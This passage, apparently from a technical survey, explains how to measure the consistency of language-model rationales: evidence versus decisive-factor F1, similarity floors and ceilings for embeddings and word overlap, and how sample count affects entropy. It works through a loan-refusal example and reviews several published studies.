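Decisive F1 applies the same idea to the deciding factors alone, dividing twice the number that both models share by the total number they name. The study's interpretation score is the share of matched groups in which both models interpreted the evidence the same way and for the same reason. The judge grouped the items before seeing which way each one pointed, so that differences in interpretation would not affect the matching.

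The loan example shows how the first two scores can come apart. Suppose the bank's model refuses two applications and gives two rationales for each:

| Application | First rationale | Second rationale | Evidence F1 | Decisive F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Debt and short job tenure, mainly debt | Debt and short job tenure, mainly job tenure | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | Debt and a house move, mainly debt | Debt and a missed payment, mainly debt | 0.5 | 1.0 |

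The rationales for A score higher on consistency of evidence because the model cited the same facts in each of them, while the rationales for B score higher on consistency of deciding factor because the model gave the same main reason in each. Both scores are correct, even though they rank A and B in opposite orders.

The study found a milder version of this reversal. It compared Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon on about 2,850 documents:

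| Models compared | Question | Same verdict | Evidence F1 | Interpretation | Decisive F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sol | Ideas | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Opus and Argon | Ideas | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Argon and Sol | Ideas | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Opus and Sol | Prose | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Opus and Argon | Prose | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Argon and Sol | Prose | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

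For every pair of models, rationales about ideas agree more on evidence than rationales about prose do, but less on interpretation and on the deciding factor. Evidence F1 and decisive F1 therefore rank the two kinds of rationale in opposite orders. The models also reached the same verdict at least 96% of the time, so agreement on a verdict is weak evidence of agreement on the deciding factor.

Some of the drop from evidence to deciding factor comes from how the scores are defined. Two rationales can share a deciding factor only if both mention the point and both treat it as decisive. A decisive F1 of 0.56 and an evidence F1 of 0.85 therefore don't mean that the models reason less consistently than they observe. The comparison between ideas and prose is safer because it uses the same score for both.

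Desai and colleagues had two people check the judge, one on 32 documents and the other on 24. Agreement was high on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa. The judge scored 0.96 with one annotator and 0.94 with the other on whether grouped items about ideas made the same point, and 0.90 and 0.96 on deciding factors for ideas.

But the annotators reviewed groups the judge had already made instead of forming their own, which makes it easy to accept any plausible grouping. This may explain why they agreed with the judge at 0.93 and 0.82, but with each other at only 0.69, on whether the judge was right to leave certain items about ideas unmatched. People who matched the items from scratch might well have produced different groups.

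The judge, Opus, was also one of the three models compared. If it favoured its own rationales, both pairs that include Opus should score higher than the pair without it. Opus and Argon do agree best on every score, but Opus and Sol score lower than Argon and Sol on evidence about ideas, so there is no clear sign of favouritism.

### Same texts, different similarity measures

The gap between metrics can look even larger when both compare the same sentences. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models rated each call on 13 qualities, such as sentiment and political risk, and justified their scores in a sentence or two. The researchers then compared the models' justifications for the same call.

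Average cosine similarity between embeddings ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, depending on the quality, with an overall average of 0.62. The Jaccard index for shared words ranged from 0.15 to 0.31, with an overall average of 0.18. A reader might conclude from cosine similarity alone that the models mostly gave the same reasons, but from the Jaccard index alone that they mostly gave different ones.

Boustanifar and Mansouri describe the similarities as generally low by either measure, but establishing that would require a chance baseline for each measure. The averages also don't show that the measures conflict. The measures would conflict only if one rated the justifications for call A as more alike than those for call B, and the other rated them as less alike.

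There is better evidence that cosine similarity contains some information about reasons. When the justifications for a call were more alike, the models' scores for it were closer together. In a regression that controlled for the company, the quality being rated and features of the text, a 0.1 rise in cosine similarity was associated with a 0.074 fall in the spread of scores, about a quarter of that spread's standard deviation. This result relates reasons to verdicts, so it doesn't show that people would consider the reasons the same. The models were also cheap and mostly old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

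The relation doesn't hold in every case. Managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on a call. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's model, Qwen, also mentioned the tariffs but scored the call 0, because it didn't count them as political risk. A metric that compares topics or evidence would treat these two justifications as similar, but one that also compares how the evidence is interpreted, as in the authorship study, would not. This problem is smaller for repeated rationales behind a single decision, since they all support the same verdict, but two of them could still use the same fact differently. Short job tenure might suggest a risk of dismissal in one rationale and a lack of savings in another.

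Political risk had the most similar justifications of all 13 qualities, even though the models' scores for it correlated at only 0.52. Sentiment scores correlated at 0.85, but their justifications were less similar (cosine similarity 0.69). This is probably partly because most calls contain little about politics, so the models often justified their political risk scores by noting that there was nothing to report. Other rationales that cite an absence may also look highly consistent.

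### Similarity of values or similarity of order

Two metrics can produce different results from the same numbers. The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which Admoni and colleagues built for their 2025 study, contains their feature attributions, or estimates of how much each prompt word mattered. Spearman's rank correlation separated one explanation from another much better than cosine similarity, the usual way to compare such attributions, which barely separated them.

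A small example shows why. Suppose four parts of a loan application contributed to the refusal and to two explanations as follows:

| | Debt | Income | Job tenure | Postcode | Cosine with refusal | Spearman with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Explanation 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Explanation 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

The value for debt is so large that the other three barely affect the cosine. Spearman's rho ignores the size of the values, so swapping income and postcode counts as much as swapping more important features would.

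Rank correlation is more useful here for detecting that the postcode played a larger part in explanation 2, while the cosine of 0.96 is the more sensible score for checking whether debt was the main factor both times. A wider spread of scores does not prove validity, because random scores would also be spread out.

These results concern inputs, not the wording of rationales, and they compare an explanation with an answer rather than with another explanation. But any metric that gives weights to reasons involves the same choice. If a model ranks five reasons each time, the metric can compare their order or their weights, and the two comparisons will differ most when one reason dominates.

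### Telling error from a difference in aim

When two metrics rank the same rationale sets differently, correcting a single component and checking whether they then agree more can help show why. Boustanifar and Mansouri did this with numerical scores rather than rationales. They had models count specific terms, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words, a task that should have left little room for disagreement. The models' ratios correlated at only 0.23 on average, and their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. Replacing these totals with the true ones raised the average correlation to 0.47. The remaining disagreement had other causes, including differences in which terms the models counted as specific.

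For consistency metrics, researchers could correct the matching of reasons by having people match them in a sample of rationale sets, then recompute the metrics from those matches. If an entailment model's mistakes had made entropy and mean agreement differ, the two should converge. Evidence F1 and decisive F1 would still differ, as they do for applications A and B, because they are designed to measure different things.

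Word overlap has no matching step to correct, so it needs another test. People could judge the sets of rationales on which two metrics disagree most, answering separately whether the rationales in each set cite the same facts and whether they give the same main reason. If one metric agrees better with people's answers to the first question and the other with their answers to the second, the metrics measure different things, and the choice between them depends on the use. An auditor who wants to know which facts the bank's model considers needs the metric that does better on facts, while an applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs the one that does better on main reasons. If one metric does better on both questions, the other is probably just less accurate.

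Choosing sets this way makes better use of the raters' time than a random sample, in which the metrics may agree on most sets. If the metrics give opposite orders on 200 comparisons and one of them matches the raters on 65%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to show that this metric is more accurate than the other on those cases. But the sample leaves out sets on which both metrics make the same mistake, so it can't replace a test on ordinary sets.

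Averaging several metrics avoids having to choose one. When Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged scores across their seven models, the ranking of calls became reliable by a common standard for 10 of the 13 qualities, but the level of the scores became reliable for only 5. Averaging consistency metrics would help less if the metrics share errors, as entailment, paraphrase detection and entropy may. The average would also be hard to interpret if the metrics are meant to measure different things. For application A, evidence F1 and decisive F1 average 0.5, which hides that the model's rationales cited exactly the same facts but gave different ones as decisive.

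## What score do unrelated rationales get?

Boustanifar and Mansouri's two averages for the same justifications, a cosine similarity of 0.62 and a word overlap of 0.18, are hard to interpret because neither measure reliably gives unrelated texts a 0. Rationales share wording from the prompt, the decision and the task even when their reasons have nothing in common. Suppose the bank's model refuses a different applicant and gives this rationale:

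- R6: The applicant missed two payments last year.

R1 (debt payments take up too much income) shares "the", "applicant" and "payments" with R6, which is 3 words out of 14, for a Jaccard index of 0.21. R1 and R2 scored lower, at 0.12, even though they give the same reason for the same refusal. One pair is weak evidence, but averaging the scores of many unrelated pairs gives the chance baseline, or floor.

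### Why embeddings rate unrelated texts as similar

Many embedding models don't spread their vectors evenly in all directions, so unrelated texts can score above the cosine of 0 that an even spread would give. Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, gives random words vectors that are similar on average, because they crowd into one part of the space.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all texts and a part specific to the text. If the common part makes up a share a of the squared length, and t is the cosine between the specific parts of two texts, then:

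cosine = a + (1 − a) × t

With a = 0.75, two texts with nothing specific in common (t = 0) get a cosine of 0.75. Two texts whose specific parts have a similarity of 0.40 get 0.85. The scores differ by only 0.10, although the second pair has much more in common.

BERTScore can give unrelated sentences high scores. To measure this, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, paired random sentences from a large collection of web pages, a million pairs for each language and embedding model, and took the average score as the floor. BLEU was around zero on the same pairs, so the sentences shared almost no wording. In a post, *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, Zhang, Kishore and Wu say that scores computed with RoBERTa-large, the model they use for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Rescaling against the floor lowered the average for a set of German-to-English translations from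 0.931 to 0.576, which implies a floor of about 0.84. In an example from the *bert score* instructions on GitHub, rescaling lowers a score from 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a floor of 0.83.

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar reported BERTScores between 0.856 and 0.923 for models' answers to paraphrased questions. If they used RoBERTa-large without rescaling, adjusting for a floor of 0.83 turns that range into 0.15 to 0.55, which means the answers differed much more than the raw scores suggest.

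More recent embedding models can have high floors too. Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2* page, which describes a model that researchers still used in 2026, reports that the model's cosines lie between about 0.7 and 1.0. The page calls this expected and says that only the order of the scores matters. The cause is a training setting called temperature, which is unrelated to sampling temperature. During training, the model picks out a text's true partner from a group of candidates, and each candidate gets a weight of exp(cosine / temperature). At E5's temperature of 0.01, a partner whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another candidate's gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. At a temperature of 0.05, it gets only 2.7 times as much. A model trained at the lower temperature can therefore succeed without pushing unrelated texts far apart. In the Hugging Face discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*,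 E5's developer gives 0.05 as the default for another popular family of models and adds that the lower temperature seemed to improve ranking.

A user in that discussion suggested rescaling the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Compared with "cat", "clock" then scored 0 and "mouse" 0.20. But this makes the zero point depend on which texts are in the list. Even if five rationales all gave the same reason, the least similar pair would score 0, so the zero point must be set using texts from outside the set.

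### Four kinds of unrelated

Random web sentences are a poor baseline for unrelated rationales, because the sentences don't share a task. At least four other comparisons are possible, and each removes a different kind of similarity.

The broadest floor is calculated from the same model's rationales for other decisions, both approvals and refusals. These rationales share the model's usual style, such as opening with "The applicant" and mentioning one fact per sentence. If a set scores above this floor, its rationales have more in common than the way the model usually writes about loans.

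Limiting the comparison to other refusals also controls for the boilerplate that goes with the label, since refusals tend to mention risk and unmet requirements whatever the applicant's circumstances. Because these texts have more in common, this floor will usually be higher than the first one.

Rationales for opposite decisions on the same loan application share a topic, and both would probably mention the same salary and debts. If the model approves the application in some runs, researchers can use the rationales from those runs. Otherwise they have to instruct it to defend an approval, and the result may not resemble a rationale the model would give for its own decision.

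The last comparison is with rationales that another model or a person gives for the same application and decision. This controls for reasons that anyone would give. If the applicant owes five times their annual income, every loan officer will mention debt, so we learn little about the model when it repeats that reason.

Measurements of the last kind exist for essay grading. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), several models and a human rater scored 30 emails by students of Chinese and explained their scores. The researchers first deleted common function words and task words such as "student" and "email", which is another way to remove some boilerplate. They then compared each model's rationales with the human ones by cosine similarity:

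| Model | Same score as the human | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

For all three models, the rationales were more alike when the scores differed. Thirty essays split into groups are too few to establish that disagreement raises similarity. Still, this suggests that much of the similarity comes from the essay and the scoring guidelines rather than the reasons for the score. But a difference of one point on a scale from 0 to 6 is far from an opposite decision, so many of the reasons may have been the same.

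### The shuffling procedure

For the first two comparisons, shuffling the rationales between decisions gives the floor:

1. Collect n rationales for each of many decisions, with the same model, prompt and sampling settings throughout.
2. Score each real set with the chosen metric.
3. Choose the pool of comparison texts, such as all refusals.
4. Build a shuffled set by drawing n rationales from the pool, each from a different decision.
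5. Score the shuffled set with exactly the same metric, including any splitting, shortening or deletion of words.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, say 1,000 times, and take the average as the floor.

Step 4 matters because pairing two rationales for the same decision would include real agreement in the floor. The pool should also contain texts of similar length, since longer texts can have a higher floor.

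If the set score is an average of pair scores, the floor is the average score of pairs from different refusals, so no shuffling is needed. Five rationales for each of 100 refusals give 123,750 such pairs, compared with 1,000 pairs within refusals. Entropy isn't an average over pairs, so its floor has to be computed from whole shuffled sets.

The shuffled scores can also be used to test whether a particular set scores higher than chance would explain. If 12 of 1,000 shuffled sets score at least as high as the real one, the probability of such a score by chance is about 13/1,001, or 1.3%. This test is weak, because a set can pass it easily and still score only slightly above the floor.

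The other two comparisons use rationales for the same application, so they need no shuffling across applications. In one, researchers score each rationale in the set against each rationale for the opposite decision. In the other, they score each rationale in the set against each rationale by the other model or person. They then average the scores for each comparison.

### Correcting for the floor

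Zhang and colleagues rescale a score so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (observed − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.75, a cosine of 0.85 becomes 0.10/0.25, or 0.40. In the simple model of embeddings above, this equals t, the similarity of the parts specific to each text. With a floor of 0.05, a word overlap of 0.25 becomes 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A negative result means the rationales are less alike than the comparison texts. For entropy, where 0 is the best score, the equivalent formula is (floor − observed) / floor, where the floor is the average entropy of the shuffled sets. With a floor of 1.50 bits, the 0.918 bits of R1, R2 and R3 would become 0.39.

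van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, correct for chance by division instead. They measure how much two top-ten lists overlap and divide by the overlap of two random lists, which is about 0.02 when there are 250 items to choose from. Division would reverse the order of the two examples, with a ratio of 1.13 for the cosine and 5 for the word overlap. But a cosine with a floor of 0.75 can't have a ratio above 1.33, even for identical texts. Ratios are therefore unsuitable for comparing metrics with very different floors.

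Calculating chance agreement from the number of options assumes that all are equally likely, which is also risky for rationales. If a model names one of ten standard reasons for each refusal and uses them equally often, two unrelated refusals will share a reason 10% of the time. If it names debt in 70% of refusals and divides the rest equally among the other nine reasons, they will share a reason 50% of the time. Estimating chance agreement by shuffling the actual rationales accounts for such preferences.

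Correcting every score with the same floor doesn't change the ranking, so it can't improve a metric's correlation with human judgments, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Using a separate floor for each model can change the ranking. Suppose model X has a raw cosine of 0.85 and a floor of 0.75, while model Y has a raw cosine of 0.80 and a floor of 0.60. X has the higher raw score, but the corrected scores are 0.40 for X and 0.50 for Y. X's raw score is inflated because X writes all its rationales in much the same way.

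A high floor also magnifies errors. If the floor in the first example were 0.73 or 0.77 instead of 0.75, the corrected cosine would be 0.44 or 0.35.

### Does the choice of baseline decide the answer?

To a large extent it does. Here is what a raw cosine of 0.85 would become under four invented but plausible floors:

| Comparison rationales | What the floor removes | Floor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
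| Other decisions | House style | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Other refusals | House style and label boilerplate | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Same application, approved | Topic | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Same application, refused by another model | Reasons anyone would give | 0.84 | 0.06 |

A researcher could make a model look consistent by choosing the first row, or inconsistent by choosing the last. Researchers would have less room to do this if they chose the comparison before seeing the scores and published the raw score with every floor.

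More seriously, subtracting a floor can remove real agreement. If the bank's model gives R1 for every refusal, sets drawn from other refusals score as high as the real sets, and the corrected score is 0. Yet anyone asked whether the rationales for one application give the same reason would say yes. The corrected score instead measures whether the reasons are specific to the application, which is also worth knowing. Subtracting the comparison with another model also removes real agreement in obvious cases, so it is better to report that figure beside the score.

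Researchers could take pairs of rationales for the same application that people judge to give different reasons, such as R1 and R3, and use their average score as the floor. These pairs share the style, label and topic but not the reason, so the floor removes only what a consistency metric should ignore. About 200 pairs from separate applications would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.007, if the scores of such pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05. But a very consistent model may produce few such pairs.

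Without labels, other refusals are probably the best default source of unrelated rationales for metrics based on wording or embeddings. Reason matching needs more care, because when two refusals both cite debt, the match is real and not an artefact of wording.

### When a correction for chance adds little

The correction has the same form as kappa, but it uses a measured floor instead of the agreement expected by chance from raters' label frequencies. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports only percent agreement because the kappas differed so little. Twelve language models with three prompts each judged 534 items five times, and each judge agreed with itself at least 95.54% of the time. Most items were chatbot responses that might be harmful or untrue, and none were pairs of rationales.

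That was reasonable for their data, because the verdicts had two options and the researchers had chosen items so that each was right about half the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 50%, and 95.54% corresponds to a kappa of 0.91. But the same percentage would give a kappa of only 0.75 if 90% of the verdicts were "same reason", and 0.23 if 97% were. The percentage also covers only repeated runs on identical inputs at temperature 0.

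### High similarity with unstable scores

The feature study by van der Ben and colleagues shows how a narrow range can mislead. Its texts explain parts of a neural network, not decisions. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to certain kinds of text. A language model reads ten examples that activate a feature and describes in a sentence or two what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The description's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

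The researchers repeated this process while changing one element at a time. These are the average similarities between descriptions of the same feature for Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models they studied. The last column is a recalculation that applies the floor of 0.83 for random web sentences:

| What changed | Cosine (E5-small-v2) | BERTScore (RoBERTa-large) | BERTScore above floor |
|---|---|---|---|
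| Only the wording, by paraphrase | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.55 |
| The random draw of examples | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.26 |
| The model writing the description | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.11 |
| The collection of texts | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.08 |

With new draws of examples, the descriptions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.892, but their prediction scores were unstable. On the main test, a feature's score in one draw essentially did not predict its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similarity between explanations stays high even when scores vary, so it can't serve as an easy check on the scores.

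The conclusion is right, but "high" is doubtful. E5's cosines start at about 0.7, so 0.892 is roughly two thirds of the way up the usable range, and the first and last rows differ by only 0.10. The BERTScores look worse, since descriptions based on different collections of texts were barely more alike than random sentences from the web. The study reports no floor of its own, and the floor for short descriptions of features is probably higher than 0.83 because they share a format. A higher floor would make the corrected scores even lower.

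One case does support the stronger claim that the same explanation can receive very different scores. Five draws for feature 2208 produced descriptions with a cosine similarity of 0.964, higher than the average for paraphrases. Their scores on the main test ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute the variation to the texts used for testing. No similarity measure could have detected this variation, because the descriptions were alike.

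There are therefore two different problems. For feature 2208, the text is stable but the test of its accuracy is not, much as a loan rationale can be consistent without being faithful. In the averages, the raw similarity may stay high even when the text varies a good deal. A bank that accepted every rationale set with an E5 cosine above 0.8 would probably accept many sets that give different reasons, since all the rationales in a set concern one applicant.

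### The ceiling can be lower than 1

The correction assumes that perfect agreement scores 1. Identical texts do get a cosine of 1, but the paraphrases in the feature study averaged 0.942 although the instructions were to keep the meaning exactly the same. If rationales give the same reason in different words, a score near that level may be the best they can reach. Both ends of the scale then need a measured value:

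corrected score = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the descriptions from different draws, a ceiling of 0.942 and a floor of 0.70 give 0.79. A floor of 0.80 gives 0.65.

The ceiling can also change which of two metrics has the higher corrected score. With a ceiling of 1, the cosine scored higher than the word overlap. Suppose instead that the ceiling is the average score for paraphrased loan rationales, which is 0.95 for cosine and 0.30 for word overlap. The cosine of 0.85, with a baseline of 0.75 for unrelated rationales, then has a corrected score of 0.50. The word overlap of 0.25, with a baseline of 0.05, has a corrected score of 0.80.

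Reason matching may score below 1 even on identical text, because splitting a rationale into reasons can give different results each time. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules and a language model to extract single claims from models' reasoning about logic puzzles. A typical puzzle claim gives the number in a particular cell, and software can check it against the board. Loan rationales have no such standard form, so one run might treat R2 (existing debts are high relative to earnings) as a single reason, while another splits it into high debts and low earnings. If the single reason matches one of those two, the Jaccard index between R2 and itself is 1/2.

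A simple calculation shows how quickly such noise adds up. Suppose each run finds any given reason with probability p, independently of other runs, and never invents one. Two runs on the same text both find a share p² of the reasons, and at least one run finds a share 2p − p². For long lists, the expected overlap is approximately:

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The ceiling is therefore about 0.82 for an extractor that misses one reason in ten and 0.67 for one that misses two in ten. LLM judges also add noise. Some of Biskupski and Kleber's judges changed a few verdicts between runs, even at temperature 0.

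Researchers can measure the ceiling by running the extraction twice on each rationale and comparing the two lists with the same matching step as in the main analysis. The second run must be fresh, because reusing a stored copy of the first list would give a false score of 1. If the ceiling is 0.82 and the floor is 0.10, an observed overlap of 0.62 rescales to 0.72, compared with 0.58 if the ceiling is assumed to be 1.

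## How do sample count and temperature change the score?

Suppose the bank's model justifies one refusal by giving reason A (debt) with probability 0.7 and reason B (a short time in the job) with probability 0.3. Even if the metric always recognises which reason a rationale gives, the score can depend on how many rationales the bank samples.

If each rationale independently gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, two rationales agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This is true of every pair, so the expected mean pairwise agreement is 0.58 for a set of any size. The probability that all n rationales agree is 0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ, which is 0.58 for two samples but falls to 0.17 for five and 0.03 for ten.

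The true entropy of the two reasons is 0.88 bits. With two samples the estimate is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.42. Five samples can split in three ways:

| Split | Probability | Estimated entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The average, weighted by probability, is 0.71 bits. The same calculation works for other sample counts and other scores:

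| Expected score | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement over pairs | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The same, counting each rationale's match with itself | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Share of sets in full agreement | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Share of sets in which at least 80% of pairs agree | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

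Of these scores, only the mean over pairs of different rationales can be compared between studies with different sample counts, and only if the studies use the same pair score, prompt and temperature.

Metrics for short outputs often count an item as consistent only if all runs agree. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which tests how well language models evaluate trust, reports an "Inconsistency Rate", the share of test items on which five runs don't all produce identical output. For the loan refusal, such a rate would be 83% with five runs but 42% with two.

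With a pass mark, such as the 80% rule that Patwardhan and colleagues applied to answers, the share of sets that pass can rise or fall as the number of samples increases. If the model gave A with probability 0.9, the share would rise from 0.59 with five samples to 0.74 with ten.

The score also depends on the sample count when each explanation is compared with an average explanation. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) and *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) make this comparison for explanations that give each word of a text a relevance score. The explanations come from 100 copies of a classifier, each trained with a different random seed. Both studies leave an explanation out of the average before correlating the two, to avoid counting its match with itself. But an average of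 many explanations contains less noise than an average of few, so the correlation rises with the count. If any two explanations correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation with the average of the others is 0.63 for five explanations, 0.67 for ten and 0.70 for 100.

### Entropy's ceiling

Entropy is highest when every rationale gives a different reason. For n samples, this maximum is log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four samples and 3.32 bits for ten. A model that never repeats a reason therefore looks more inconsistent as the number of samples grows.

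Raj and colleagues (2023) measured the entropy of answers to factual questions. With four paraphrases of each question, entropy can't exceed 2 bits, and the two weakest models averaged 1.9. When the researchers asked one fixed question at a range of temperatures, the same two models averaged 3.0 bits, which is only possible with more than four samples.

The paper doesn't state how many temperatures it used. Its illustration of the method shows four, but the same two models averaged 3.2 bits in this condition with the researchers' prompting method. Even if that figure is rounded up from 3.15, it requires at least nine answers per question, since 2 to the power 3.15 is about 8.9.

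The difference in sample count makes two metrics contradict each other:

| Model | Entailment, paraphrases | Entailment, temperatures | Entropy, paraphrases | Entropy, temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 35.5 | 67.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 16.2 | 29.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| OPT-125M | 9.7 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

For all eight models in the study, answers are more consistent across temperatures than across paraphrases when measured by entailment, but less consistent when measured by entropy. If there were ten temperatures, dividing each entropy by its maximum possible value would resolve this contradiction. Entropy for text-davinci-003 would then be 70% of the maximum across paraphrases and 48% across temperatures, and for OPT-125M it would be 95% and 90%.

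Dividing by the ceiling does not always work, though. In the loan example, which has only two reasons, the expected entropies for two, five and ten samples would become 0.42, 0.31 and 0.24. The score would then fall as the sample count grows, instead of rising as the raw score does, even though the model stays the same.

A safer method is to reduce the larger set to the size of the smaller one. A researcher with ten rationales can compute the entropy of every possible subset of five and average the results. If seven of the ten give A and three give B, the entropy of the full set is 0.88 bits and the average over subsets of five is 0.79 bits. The second figure can be compared with the entropy from a study that sampled five rationales.

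### Correcting for reasons not yet seen

Entropy estimates tend to be too low because the entropy curve bends downwards. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), which is mainly about diversity scores for generated samples, gives the standard argument. Each cluster's sampled share is right on average, but because of the curve's shape, the effects of shares that are too high and too low don't cancel when entropy is calculated. For a fixed number of clusters m and a large number of samples n, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/2n nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. For the two loan reasons and ten samples, the formula gives 0.07 bits, close to the actual shortfall of 0.08.

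The oldest correction, usually called Miller-Madow, adds this amount back, with m as the number of clusters in the sample. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) credits it to Miller. In the loan example, the correction raises the expected entropy to 0.57 bits for two samples, 0.83 for five and 0.87 for ten. It can't help when all five rationales happen to give A, because a single cluster gets no correction. It also corrects too little when the sample misses many reasons.

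Newer corrections estimate how much is missing, using methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey failed to find. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* builds on two of these methods. Suppose that of ten rationales, five cite debt, three cite job tenure, one cites missed payments, and one cites a house move. The last two are singletons, because no other rationale in the set matches them. The Good-Turing method takes the share of singletons, 0.2, as the probability that the next rationale will give a new reason. It then divides the number of distinct reasons observed by the remaining probability to estimate the total number of reasons, 4/(1 − 0.2) = 5.

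The Chao-Shen method uses the same figure to correct the entropy. It reduces every observed share by 20% to account for unseen reasons, and gives extra weight to rare reasons because a sample could easily have missed them. The entropy of this set is 1.69 bits uncorrected, 1.90 with Miller-Madow and 2.09 with Chao-Shen.

Good-Turing divides by zero when every rationale is in a cluster of its own. The paper therefore combines it with a second cluster count based on an entailment model's graded probabilities. It tested the combination on sentence-length answers by five open-weight models to questions from four datasets. With ten samples, the combined estimates were closer than the uncorrected ones to a reference value from 100 samples in all 20 model-dataset pairs. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

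The correction sometimes overshoots. For three questions, a very rare answer appeared among the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high even with 100 samples. Clustering errors can also raise entropy, for example when the entailment model fails to match R1 and R2. For questions with several meanings, the paper's clustering method agreed with a person's sorting of GPT-4o-mini's short answers on 85% of pairs. At that rate, about seven of the 45 pairs in a set of ten would be wrong. The resulting false singletons would cause a correction for unseen reasons to overestimate how many there are.

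In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) compared eight entropy estimators on simulated data, where the true entropy is known. They drew ten items at a time from populations with 2 to 50 categories. With more than ten equally common categories, the typical error was 1.39 without correction, 0.73 with Chao-Shen and 0.49 with their own method. With ten categories or fewer, the errors were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25. Methods with little bias tended to vary more from sample to sample, and they note that no unbiased estimator exists in general.

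The improvement was smaller on a practical task. When McCabe and Huang used entropy to detect wrong answers by language models, their method and four other corrected estimators did better than uncorrected semantic entropy, but the overall scores of these five differed by at most about 0.00055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depends only on how a metric orders the answers, so correction is likely to matter more for comparing entropies from different sample counts than for ranking decisions within a single study.

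A researcher could also test a metric on rationales whose true entropy is known. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) tests its estimator on artificial texts mixed in fixed proportions, such as 20%, 30% and 50%, using 30, 50 or 70 texts at a time. Mixing paraphrases of known loan reasons in the same way would show the combined error from a metric's clustering and formula.

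### An interval for one rationale set

Ten rationales form 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If the model produces one unusual rationale, all nine pairs that include it fail to agree. In the loan example, the mean agreement of a ten-rationale set has a standard deviation of 0.13. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.07 and make the interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

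The solution is to resample rationales rather than pairs. For a bootstrap interval, the researcher draws ten rationales at random from the set, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. The calculation has to skip pairs of copies of the same rationale, because copies always agree. Otherwise the mean is too high by (1 − C)/n on average, or about 0.05 for a set with seven As and three Bs.

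Another method, the jackknife, leaves out each rationale in turn and measures how much the score changes, so it creates no copies. For the same set, C is 0.53. It falls to 0.50 without one of the As and rises to 0.61 without one of the Bs. The standard error is the square root of (n − 1)/n times the sum of the squared differences between these leave-one-out scores and their average, which is 0.15 here. The 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.83, which is too wide to show whether this refusal rests on a stable reason.

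Resampling needs more care with entropy because a resample can lose clusters but never gain new ones. Resampled entropies are therefore lower on average than the original estimate, which is already too low.

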